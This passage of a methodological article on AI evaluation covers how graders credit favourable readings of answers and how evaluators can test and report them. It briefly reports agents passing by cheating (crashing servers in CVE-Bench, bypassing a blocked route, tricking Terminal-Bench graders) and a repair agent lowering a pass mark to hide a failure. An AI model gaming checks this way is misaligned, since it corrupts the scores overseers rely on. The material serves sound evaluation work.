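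RENT did better than a reward for format alone in 21 of 25 combinations of model and test. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 82.7% with RENT and 74.9% with the format reward. That 7.8-point difference is far more informative than a rise from near zero. One limitation is that, except on GSM8K, the models trained on the test questions, though without the answers.

The control also works only if it fixes the format. After training for format on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 28.0% of that test's school problems, compared with 64.5% after RENT. A model that solves three quarters of a set of competition problems should solve most school problems, so the format reward probably failed to fix the format on this test. Some of RENT's 36-point advantage on GSM8K may well come from format.

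A small experiment from 2026 shows that a format reward can destroy a skill. The experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 GSM8K problems and asked it to put each final answer between two tags. One run rewarded only the tags, another rewarded correct answers under a lenient matching rule, and a third combined the two, with 30% of the weight on format. The table shows format compliance (the share of responses with the tags) and accuracy, which the experimenter measured by taking the last number in each response.

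| Reward | Format compliance, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Correct answers only | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| Both | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

With the format reward, compliance reached 0.968 after 20 steps, but accuracy had fallen to 0.060. The run would have looked almost perfect judged by reward alone, because a wrong answer between tags earned as much as a correct one. Rewarding only correct answers did not teach the model to use the tags. The combined reward improved both accuracy and compliance.

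The experiment is too small to show how often this happens. It used one random seed, and each check during training covered only 50 problems. The last-number rule did well when the experimenter compared it with a language model's reading of 500 responses, but those responses apparently came from the untrained model. A model trained to produce tags might put other numbers after its answer, and the rule would then exaggerate the fall in accuracy.

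In later runs from the same experiment, whether training appeared to help depended on how the answers were generated and graded. One model had trained with the last-number rule as its reward. When the experimenter sampled its answers at random and graded them by that rule, its score rose from 0.265 to 0.325. When the model always chose its most likely next word and a language model graded the answers, it scored 0.320, compared with 0.460 for the untrained model, a difference of seven answers on 50 problems.

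It isn't clear why format training helped Wang and colleagues' model and ruined this one, because the models, prompts and training settings all differ. But format-only training may also add or remove other abilities, so a score after it can't be assumed to equal the untrained model's score with the format corrected.

### Rewriting the harness

A developer can also improve an agent without training the model, by changing its harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control loop. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (October 2026) studied what such changes achieve. They left a smaller model unchanged and had Claude Opus 5 repeatedly rewrite that model's harness, using the scores and records of earlier attempts. They kept the version that did best on validation tasks.

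Comparing harnesses first required dealing with graders whose scores mixed format with ability. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Under exact matching, Qwen3-32B scored lower on them than the much smaller Qwen3-8B, averaged over 128 attempts per question. The larger model often answered in full sentences. When asked whether Loudspeakers or Marcy Playground formed first, it replied "Marcy Playground was formed first," and the grader marked this wrong because the answer key has only the band's name.

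Kim and colleagues' replacement grader passes an answer if it contains the key and a language model judge also confirms that it is correct. With this grader, the 32B model ranks above the 8B model. Requiring both avoids the main weakness of containment grading, because the judge can reject an answer that lists several candidates. The judge can't pass an answer that lacks the key's text, so a correct answer in different words would still fail.

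On AppWorld, agents write code to operate simulated applications, and the original grader ranked GPT-OSS-120B below GPT-OSS-20B. Some tasks ask for an action and no answer, and an agent could fail by giving an answer anyway. The relaxed grader keeps every original pass. It also accepts a failed attempt at an action if all three of these conditions hold:

- the applications end up in the required state
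- the run recorded no execution error
- the only failed check concerns an answer that nobody requested.

This change also reversed the ranking. Few wrong attempts are likely to benefit from it, because the agent must still do everything the task required.

In both cases, the old grader was distrusted partly because it ranked a smaller model first. Producing the expected ranking is weak evidence for a grader, as it was for Jo and colleagues' extraction method. The stronger evidence for the new HotpotQA grader is that the answers the old one rejected are plainly correct.

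### How much of the gain is new ability?

Kim and colleagues don't report what percentage of the gains comes from format rather than ability. Their relaxed graders remove much of the format effect on HotpotQA and AppWorld before the comparison, but the main search for better harnesses used the original graders. A rewrite that only shortened correct answers could therefore do well in the search and gain little in the final results. The researchers repeated the search with the relaxed graders and reached similar conclusions.

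They do separate elicitation, meaning more frequent success on tasks the old harness could already solve, from expansion, meaning success on additional tasks. With each harness, GPT-OSS-20B made 64 attempts at every task in three tests with fixed inputs. Symptom2Disease asks for a diagnosis, LawBench for the criminal charges in a case, and USPTO for the ingredients of a chemical reaction. The table splits the gain in average accuracy, in percentage points, between elicitation and expansion.

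| Test | Total gain | Tasks solved at least once with both harnesses | Newly solved tasks | Lost tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom2Disease | 2.57 | +2.63 | +0.38 | −0.43 |
| LawBench | 25.14 | +21.02 | +4.64 | −0.52 |
| USPTO | 3.39 | +3.25 | +0.19 | −0.05 |

On LawBench, the new harness raised average accuracy from 18.86% to 44.00%, but the share of tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts rose only from 53% to 56%. About 84% of the gain came from tasks that the model had already solved occasionally. A model may succeed more often on such tasks because it follows the required layout or because the harness shows it more relevant examples, so the 84% isn't an estimate of how much of the gain came from formatting.

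A task solved once in 64 attempts may also have been solved by chance. Symptom2Disease has 22 possible answers, so by the chance formula, someone guessing at random would get about 95% of the tasks right at least once. The model scored 95.8% with the old harness and 94.8% with the new one, so these figures show very little about which diagnoses it can make. Kim and colleagues do compare both harnesses with random guessing at four and eight attempts, and both score well above chance there. The calculation doesn't work for LawBench, because its answers are open-ended lists.

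One part of the new harness was clearly a convention. If a test had many short labels, the harness used a prompt that allowed several labels separated by semicolons. That suits LawBench, where a case can involve several charges. When Kim and colleagues moved the harness to Banking77, which requires exactly one label for each customer query, it applied the same rule. For a customer who needed a new card and lived in the United States, the model answered "order_physical_card; country_support", but the key had only "country_support". With 64 attempts, the new harness's solve rate on Banking77 was 11 percentage points lower than the old one's.

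Other gains were unrelated to format. One HotpotQA question asks about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The old harness repeated the original question in its second search and never found the article on the producer, George Litto, in 128 attempts. After finding his name, the new harness searched for it, which led to the article in 125 of its attempts and a correct answer in 122. Even the most lenient grader could not have extracted that answer from the old harness's outputs.

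New ability was harder to find on the difficult questions. With 128 attempts, Qwen3-8B solved 70.7% of the hard HotpotQA questions using the old harness and 70.7% to 73.2% using the selected new harnesses. Qwen3-32B solved 78.0% using the old harness. The improvement on hard AppWorld tasks was larger, from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%. Kim and colleagues then repeated the HotpotQA search with more hard questions. Average accuracy on those questions rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, but the share solved at least once stayed at 73.2%.

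### Training on two conflicting conventions

The studies so far did not control how the models had learned their conventions. *The Free-Recipe Limit* taught conventions deliberately. It randomly split a set of mathematics problems into two halves, with the correct answers written as numerals, such as 12, in one half and as words, such as "twelve", in the other. In another version, the halves used Arabic and Roman numerals.

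The researchers trained one model on the halves in sequence, which they call blocked training, and another on a shuffled mixture of the same problems. They then tested both models on new problems, with four attempts each, and counted only answers in the convention that the blocked model had learned last. The table gives the shuffled model's accuracy minus the blocked model's, for Qwen2.5-7B. The last column uses what the researchers call convention-agnostic scoring, which counts each problem under whichever convention gives the model the higher score.

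| Conventions | Last-trained convention only | Better convention on each problem |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals and words | −0.0985 | −0.0084 |
| Arabic and Roman numerals | −0.1180 | +0.0308 |

Under the original rule, blocked training appears to improve mathematical performance by 10 to 12 percentage points. Under the agnostic rule, the differences are less than twice the study's noise level of 0.0191. Most of the apparent advantage came from the blocked model's tendency to use the convention it had learned last. When the researchers stated the convention in the input during training, the difference in how often the models chose each convention nearly disappeared.

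The agnostic score can understate a model's ability because one convention is chosen for all four attempts at a problem. Suppose two models solve the same problem correctly on every attempt. One writes "12" four times and scores 4 out of 4. The other writes "12" twice and "twelve" twice, so it scores only 2 out of 4 under either convention.

This probably explains two cases where a difference remained. The difference was 2.6 times the noise level for a 14B model and 4.65 times in an artificial version where half the training answers were too high by one. Adding the scores under the two conventions avoids the problem because each correct attempt then counts once, and it reduces the differences to 1.64 and 0.27 times the noise level. For Roman numerals at 7B, however, the sum still changed by 0.0465, or 2.62 times the noise level, so the evidence that only the notation changed is weaker there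 than for words and numerals.

An attempt to repeat the experiment with a naturally occurring conflict failed because of the grader. The researchers found 1,137 problems for which public datasets give the same value in different forms, such as ¾ and 0.75. Before training, they confirmed that the two answers differed as text. But the grader compared mathematical values and treated all 250 test pairs as equal, so it couldn't show which form a model preferred after any of the 40 training runs.

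### Why the better reading is fair here

Crediting the better reading is easier to defend in this experiment than in most of the earlier cases. The training data define the two readings, so nobody added one after seeing that it would make an answer correct. Both models get credit for the better of the same two readings. The researchers want to know whether one way of training produces more ability than the other, so they need the difference between the models' scores to be accurate, even if the scores themselves are not. Any credit that both models receive equally for lucky answers cancels out of that difference.

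Chance matches could still distort the difference if one model gave more wrong answers, or if its wrong answers matched more often. Even if both models' wrong answers were equally likely to match, a real gap would shrink, which matters here because the gap nearly vanished. But more than 90% of wrong answers would have to match by chance to shrink a gap of 0.0985 to 0.0084, which isn't plausible for words and numerals. If the answer is 12, "thirteen" is as wrong as 13, so accepting both notations gives a wrong answer almost no extra chance of matching.

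In the artificial conflict, by contrast, the grader accepts both 12 and 13 when the true answer is 12, so a model that mistakenly counts one too many can receive credit for following the other convention. If one way of training produced more of these errors, its better-reading score would be higher, and even adding the scores under both conventions would count the errors as solutions.

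## How to test for favourable readings and report them

The six cases differ in who or what chose the reading, how much information that person or program had at the time, and the direction of the errors.

| Case | Who chose the reading | When | Level of the choice | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction rules for short answers | The author of the rule | Before grading | Whole test | Usually rejects correct answers |
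| τ-bench's text matching | The grading program, using the key | During grading | Each answer | Accepts wrong answers |
| CORE-Bench's December 2025 review | The benchmark's developers | After reading one agent's failures | Each disputed task | Fixes false rejects but leaves false accepts |
| MagTrace | The researchers | Mostly after reading answers | Rules for all answers | Too harsh at first, possibly too generous later |
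| Erdős problems | The agent | While solving | Each problem | Credits answers to the wrong question, if any valid reading counts |
| Training on two notations | The grading program, from two readings set by the training data | During grading | Each problem | Rejects correct answers, if only one notation counts |

Luck can raise a score most when the grader has the answer key and picks a reading separately for each answer. The final score doesn't show who picked the readings, so an evaluator needs other evidence to tell competence from a favourable reading. Six tests can provide some of this evidence, five using saved outputs and one by running the agent again.

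### Scramble the answer key

If an output matches the answer to a different task, the match is luck. The scrambled-key baseline measures how often this happens:

1. Save the agent's outputs and the list of accepted readings.
2. Shuffle the key so that each output faces the answer to another task.
3. Grade the outputs as before, with the same readings and the same freedom to choose among them.
4. Repeat with many shuffles and average the pass rates.

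The average pass rate against shuffled keys estimates c, the chance that a wrong answer passes. For the agent that solves 40 of 100 tasks, a grader that tries eight readings on each answer would pass about 34% of the outputs against a shuffled key, compared with about 5% for a grader that allows only the stated convention. If the grader chooses one reading for the whole test, it has to choose the best one again after every shuffle.

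The shuffle should stay within tasks that have the same kind of answer. If half the answers are numbers and half are colours, an unrestricted shuffle pairs about half the outputs with the wrong kind of answer, so the baseline comes out about half as high as it should.

*Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check at Meta. The system builds coding benchmarks from changes that the company's engineers have merged. An agent gets the description of a change and writes its own patch, and a language model scores that patch from 0 to 100 against the engineers' patch. Shahidi and colleagues re-scored the patches of four models on about 50 tasks with several graders they had deliberately broken.

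| Grader | Pass rates of the four models |
|---|---|
| Working grader | 64% to 73% |
| Engineers' patches shuffled among tasks | 0% |
| Task description only, without the engineers' patch | 90% to 100% |
| Agent's own account of its work, without the code | 90% to 96% |
| Pass mark lowered to 10 out of 100 | 98% to 100% |

Nothing passed with the shuffled patches, so the working grader gives no credit for a patch that belongs to a different change. But long answers such as patches rarely match by accident, so a benchmark with one-word answers could do much worse. The graders that weren't given the engineers' patch passed nearly everything but still ranked the models in the expected order, which is another reason not to treat an expected ranking as evidence of good grading.

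Testing a grader with a scrambled key doesn't show whether it accepts answers that are wrong but close. When Shahidi and colleagues submitted only the first half of the files in an engineer's change, the working grader passed 8% to 28% of these partial patches. A scrambled key also doesn't reveal that a grader ignores lost minus signs, because answers with the wrong sign mismatch the scrambled key just as other answers do. Evaluators can test for this by writing answers with typical mistakes and checking that the grader rejects them.

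### Choose the reading on one half of the tasks

When a grader picks one reading for a whole test, the evaluator can check whether the choice reflects the agent's habit or luck by splitting the tasks into two random halves. The evaluator finds the reading that scores highest on one half, then scores the other half under that reading alone. Repeating this with the halves swapped and averaging the two results uses every task.

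If the reading is chosen on one half of the tasks, a consistent habit also raises the agent's score on the other half, but luck doesn't. With eight readings and 100 tasks, a guesser that averages 5% under any single reading averages about 8% under its best one, but still 5% on the half not used to choose the reading. An agent that solves 40% of the tasks and always writes the column first would score about 43% on both halves.

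Mistakes can carry over too. An agent that always confuses the two axes looks the same in this test as one that always writes the column first. The split also can't help if the grader picks a reading for each answer separately, because the evaluator then has no single reading to apply to the other half. The evaluator would first have to write a rule that doesn't use the answer key, such as reading every number above 1 as a percentage.

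Whoever writes the list of readings shouldn't have seen the second half. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives similar advice to evaluators who adjust prompts, settings or other parts of a test. It suggests exploring with two to five items, tuning on 70% to 80%, and keeping 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. It calls tuning on the final items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. Sun and Peng could have applied the same idea to MagTrace by using nine of the 18 materials to settle their scoring rules and reporting scores for the other nine.

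The final set needs to be large enough to be useful. *Benchmark Factory* sets aside 20% of its tasks, which left only 21 to 24 graded tasks per benchmark. On one benchmark, the strongest model beat another by 10 points on the main set but tied with it on the reserved tasks. With 24 tasks, passing one more task raises the score by about 4 points.

Shahidi and colleagues also learned to make the scoring harder to change. *Benchmark Factory* uses an AI agent to repair benchmarks that give implausible results. In an early trial, one model scored 0% because its identifier was invalid and it never ran, but the agent responded by lowering the pass mark from 80 to 60. The system now checks that the runs worked before it interprets a score, changes the pass mark only as a last resort, and changes the grader only with evidence from outside the benchmark.

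### State the convention and run the agent again

An evaluator can also add a line to the instructions that names the convention, run the agent again, and grade the new outputs under that convention only. The score should rise if the agent had been doing correct work in another convention, and stay about the same if it had only been lucky.

If the 40% agent follows the new instructions every time, its stated-convention score rises from about 32% to 43%, as it would after training on the convention alone. The remaining 17 points of its old favourable-reading score came from luck.

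In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) rewrote the instructions in OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer, to make the conditions for success explicit. They had each agent attempt every task three times with each version of the instructions.

| Model | Average success, original | Average success, clarified | All three attempts succeed, original | All three attempts succeed, clarified |
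|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 35.7% | 38.2% |

Clearer instructions helped GPT-5 most and cut Claude's lead over it from 12.6 points to 5.0. Claude's gain in average success was not statistically significant. Unclear tasks can therefore distort a comparison even when every agent gets the same tasks.

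Some of the improvement may not come from removing ambiguity. The rewriting drew on the tasks' grading scripts, so some instructions may have included hints, although Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried to leave out anything that would make a task trivial. Someone who knows what the task is meant to ask, but hasn't seen the agents' outputs, could write a safer clarification that names only the missing convention.

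Extra attempts can also raise scores. In another condition, the agents kept the original instructions and could retry up to five times, learning only that they had failed. GPT-5 reached 64.5%, below its score from one attempt with clarified instructions, but Kimi reached 62.3%, well above its clarified score. Agents should therefore get the same number of attempts with both versions of the instructions, preferably several, because results on the same task vary between runs. LAMBDA's strict grades differed between its two runs on 34 of 153 tasks.

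### Review passes as well as failures

To find out what an agent meant by a particular answer, someone has to read its working, because chance calculations and reruns don't show this. A blind reviewer gets the question and the output, but not the key, the grade or the agent's name, and writes down what answer the agent gave and in which convention. The evaluator compares this answer with the key only after the reviewer has recorded it. If a second person reviews some of the same outputs, disagreements between the two reviewers show how often the meaning is unclear.

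The sample has to include passes. If a reviewer reads a random 30 of the 40% agent's 60 favourable passes, they should find about ten that are undeserved. This gives an estimate of 20 undeserved passes among all 60, with a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 27. Reading the 40 failures instead would reveal no grading errors, because all of those answers are wrong.

Guidance for evaluators often focuses on failures. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends reading transcripts, "particularly transcripts of failed runs or anomalous outputs". Under the example protocol of METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, someone reads every run that earned less than full marks and checks that neither the task nor the scoring was to blame. This suits METR because its protocol is meant to detect dangerous abilities, so overlooking a success would be the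 worse mistake. An evaluator who wants to show that an agent is reliable has more reason to read the runs that passed.

In 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched the records of past tests for agents that had passed by cheating. In at least 4.8% of the records from CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, agents had passed by crashing the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. The corresponding figures on two other benchmarks were 0.3% or less. Crashing a server has nothing to do with conventions, but a review that covers only failures would miss it, just as it misses lucky readings.

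In the review of *Benchmark Factory*, three engineers rated 58 of the grader's verdicts, including both passes and failures, and found 40 correct, 13 arguable and five wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader had failed agents for missing details, such as the priority of an item, that were in the engineers' patch but not in the task description. However, only one engineer rated each task, and the engineers could see the models' names and the grader's reasoning, which may have made them more likely to agree with the grader.

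### Search the records automatically

The record of one agent's work can be too long to read in full, so some evaluators use language models to search it for problems. Mohl and colleagues tested how well this works for ambiguous answer formats. Two models scanned 895 records, and people then judged 163 of them. The figures below are adjusted for how the researchers chose those 163.

| Scanner | Flawed records it flagged | Sound records it left alone |
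|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 89% |
| A flag from either model | 61% | 87% |

Together, the two models found about six in ten flawed records, though the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 89%. The results also imply that only about three in ten of their combined flags were right, so a person has to check each one. The human reviewers could see the scanners' output before deciding, which may have increased the agreement between them.

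When scanning works, it finds faults that are easy to fix. In one CORE-Bench task, the agent had to report the colour of a line, and the grader accepted "blue" but not "light blue". On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix bugs in real software, some reasonable repairs failed because the tests required a particular directory name that the task hadn't mentioned.

A scan that finds nothing is weak evidence unless it covers many records. Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 120 scanned records without a flaw are enough to rule out a flaw rate of 5% or more, assuming that the scanner finds half of all flaws. GPT-5.4 found only a quarter of the ambiguous formats, and a scanner with that detection rate would need about 240 records by the same calculation. Scanning more records does not help to find a fault that leaves no trace in them, such as a bug in the scoring code.

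### Suspect the task when every agent fails

Comparing several agents can reveal faults in a task or its grader that are hard to see in one agent's results. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) describes 41 kinds of task in electrical engineering, such as calculating a short-circuit current, and a program grades each answer by recalculating the physics. Trashchenkov takes failures as information about the agents if they fail a task in different ways, but suspects the task or the grader first if they all fail in the same way.

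This rule exposed unstated conventions, field descriptions that didn't match what the grader expected, and comparisons that rejected acceptable answers. In each case, the agents succeeded after Trashchenkov corrected the specification. This is the same test as stating the convention and running the agent again.

In one task, the grader relied on a mistake about the physics. The agents had to locate a fault on a power network using indicators that register the surge of current flowing to the fault. Suppose a line has indicators at points 1 to 4, counting from the source, and the fault is between points 2 and 3. Indicators 1 and 2 register the surge, but 3 and 4 don't. The grader wrongly assumed that the first indicator beyond the fault would also register the surge, so it would place this fault between points 1 and 2. On a real test case, three agents chose the section that fitted both the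 indicators and the customers' complaints, and the grader marked all three wrong.

The benchmark's own checks had missed this error because they compared the grader with a reference solver that used the same faulty function. For three of the 41 kinds of task, Trashchenkov also compares the grader with answers worked out by hand, which can catch such errors.

Shared failures don't always mean a task is faulty. All three agents also failed in the same way on a task about scheduling energy storage, and an inspection found nothing wrong with the task. Trashchenkov points out that the rule becomes less useful as tasks get harder, because agents then often fail tasks that have no fault. Agents may also share a misreading if they learned from similar text. Shared failure is stronger evidence of a fault when the agents all give the same detailed answer, as they did for the power line.

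*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) investigated 125 command-line tasks that no agent had honestly passed. The checks included running the task author's solution, which should pass, and an empty solution, which should fail.

| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The task appears sound and unsolved | 78 |
| The author's own solution fails | 14 |
| Technical breakdowns caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
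| Agents can pass only by tricking the grader | 4 |
| Too little evidence to decide | 21 |

Even the 78 are provisional, since 53 of them rest on a single run of the author's solution. These two controls are also useful for testing accepted readings. A grader should pass the author's solution in every form the evaluator means to accept, and it should fail an empty answer. On τ-bench's impossible requests, an empty answer passed.

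Evaluators should be equally suspicious when every agent passes. In CVE-Bench, agents kept succeeding at one type of attack that required them to make a web application contact a forbidden server. Zhu and colleagues found that the agents could contact the server directly. Once the researchers blocked this route, success rates fell by 10%.

### What a report should state

Readers can judge a favourable-reading score only if they know how the evaluator arrived at it. Existing guidance asks for some of this. The checklist by Zhu and colleagues covers equivalent expressions, required formats and guessing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Best Practices for Evaluations* tells developers to remove differences in spacing, case and format before comparing answers or, if the task requires an exact match, to document that requirement. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a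 general format for reporting results that draws on 52 papers. An NVIDIA evaluation tool puts responses from which it couldn't extract an answer into a separate category.

| What to state | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|
| The accepted readings, and how many there are | Zhu and colleagues: accept equivalent expressions and specify the format. UK AI Security Institute: document exact matching |
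| When the evaluator fixed them | Reuel and colleagues: record the plan and protocol set before the run |
| Whether the grader chose for each answer, each agent or the whole test | International Network: document how several attempts at an item combine into one score |
| The stated-convention and favourable-reading scores, side by side | Zhu and colleagues: give evidence of how much a known flaw affects the results |
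| The scrambled-key baseline for both scores | Zhu and colleagues: include suitable baselines and make guessing unlikely to succeed |
| The share of passes that needed a reading other than the stated one | NVIDIA: count unreadable responses separately |
| Every post hoc change and its effect on the scores | International Network: record what changed, why, and how it affected the results |

The International Network's rule on changes is almost exactly what is needed for a post hoc scoring change. The other requests are more general, and an evaluator could meet most of them without disclosing that the grader tried eight readings of every answer. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidelines in January 2026 that include a section on analysing and reporting results.

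Most published scores come with far less information than this. Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result, such as the prompt template. These settings affect how a model produces its answers, so a result could include all of them and still leave out how the grader read those answers. However, the format records the metric separately from the benchmark, so an evaluator could enter the strict and favourable scores as two metrics.

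Publishing two scores has precedent. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR's estimate for that model was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures. If they counted as successes, it was more than 270 hours, which is beyond the range where METR considers the test reliable. A reader who saw only one of these figures would not know how much it depended on the scoring rule.

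*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the same approach to ratings of published studies. It gives its own ratings, then estimates how far they would move if a conservative or a generous rater decided the borderline cases. It also describes how each rater would decide. For example, the generous rater would be more lenient towards a study that tested only one family of models if that family was representative of the most capable models. Evaluators of agents could describe the readings they accept just as concretely.

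### A model paragraph

A report on the agent that solves 40 of 100 tasks might read as follows. The reviewers' findings and the change to the grader are invented for the example.

> The agent attempted 100 tasks whose instructions specified one convention. The grader also accepted the opposite sign, the other axis order and the other starting number, in any combination, which makes eight readings. We fixed this list before the first run. The grader chose the most favourable reading separately for each answer. The agent passed 32% of the tasks under the stated convention (95% interval 24% to 42%) and 60% under the most favourable reading (50% to 69%). Against a scrambled key, the same outputs scored 5% and 34% respectively. After correcting for chance, we estimate that the agent solved 40% of the tasks (26% to 54%). Of its 60 passes, 28 needed a reading other than the stated one. Two reviewers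 who did not have the key found that the agent had meant the credited answer in 11 of those 28. After reading the outputs, we made one change to the grader, which now ignores a full stop at the end of an answer. This added one pass to each score.

Readers who need answers in the stated convention can use the 32%, and those who want to know how many tasks the agent can solve can use the 40%. The 60% would be misleading by itself.

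### Which error is worse depends on the claim

If a developer argues that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the worse mistake is to fail the model when it has succeeded, because someone who wanted to misuse it could correct the wrong units or swapped axes themselves. A generous grader is therefore the cautious choice, and a low score under it is strong evidence that the ability is missing. If the developer argues instead that customers can rely on the model, the worse mistake is to pass a wrong answer, so a strict grader is the cautious choice.

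The International Network says that an evaluation's purpose affects how evaluators should score and report the results. It suggests average accuracy for measuring typical performance and worst-case figures for assessing risk. METR's example protocol has a more specific policy for safety arguments that depend on 95% confidence that a model is below some threshold. If the confidence interval includes the threshold, the evaluator should either test more or treat the model as above it. The policy is about statistical uncertainty, but the same reasoning applies to uncertainty about what an answer means.

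Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that can solve half of a set of dangerous tasks, and it is testing the 40% agent. The agent's favourable-reading score of 60% is above the threshold. Correcting for chance lowers the estimate to 40%, but the interval of 26% to 54% still includes 50%. Under METR's rule, the company would have to add the safeguards or test more. With 400 tasks and the same pass rates, the interval would narrow to about 33% to 47%, and the company could reasonably conclude that the model is below the threshold.

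METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, and concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on earlier ones. The interval matters because a cautious conclusion of this kind has to hold for a model with a horizon of 350 minutes as well as for one at the central estimate.

Generous grading has drawbacks when the purpose is safety. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. A very generous grader can also make the test useless. If wrong answers pass 34% of the time, a model with no ability scores about 34%, so without a correction for chance, no result could show that it falls below a 30% threshold. Tasks with long or detailed answers avoid much of this problem.

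An evaluator comparing two agents should use the same accepted readings, review and correction for both, without leaning towards generous or strict scoring. The evaluator should also check whether the same agent wins under the strict and favourable scores.

### Is the convention part of the job?

One could object that using the right convention is part of the job, so an agent that gives the right number in the wrong unit has failed. When the user has specified a format, Zhu and colleagues count not following it as a true failure. In an example from Trashchenkov, an agent reported a fault current a thousand times too small. A grader that accepted both amperes and kiloamperes might pass such an answer, but an engineer who relied on it could install a circuit breaker that can't interrupt the real current.

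The objection holds for stated conventions, and a test of whether an agent is ready for such work should use the strict score as its main result. The favourable score is still useful for diagnosis. For the 40% agent, a clearer prompt or a program that converts its answers could raise the strict score from 32% to 43%. Solving the other 60% of the tasks would require a more capable agent.

If the instructions don't specify a convention, the agent isn't at fault for not guessing the one in the key. But a competent professional would say which convention they had used, and an agent can too. A grader could therefore accept a convention that differs from the key's only if the output names it. For example, "Row 5, column 3" would pass whichever order the key uses, while a bare "(3, 5)" would have to match the key as written.
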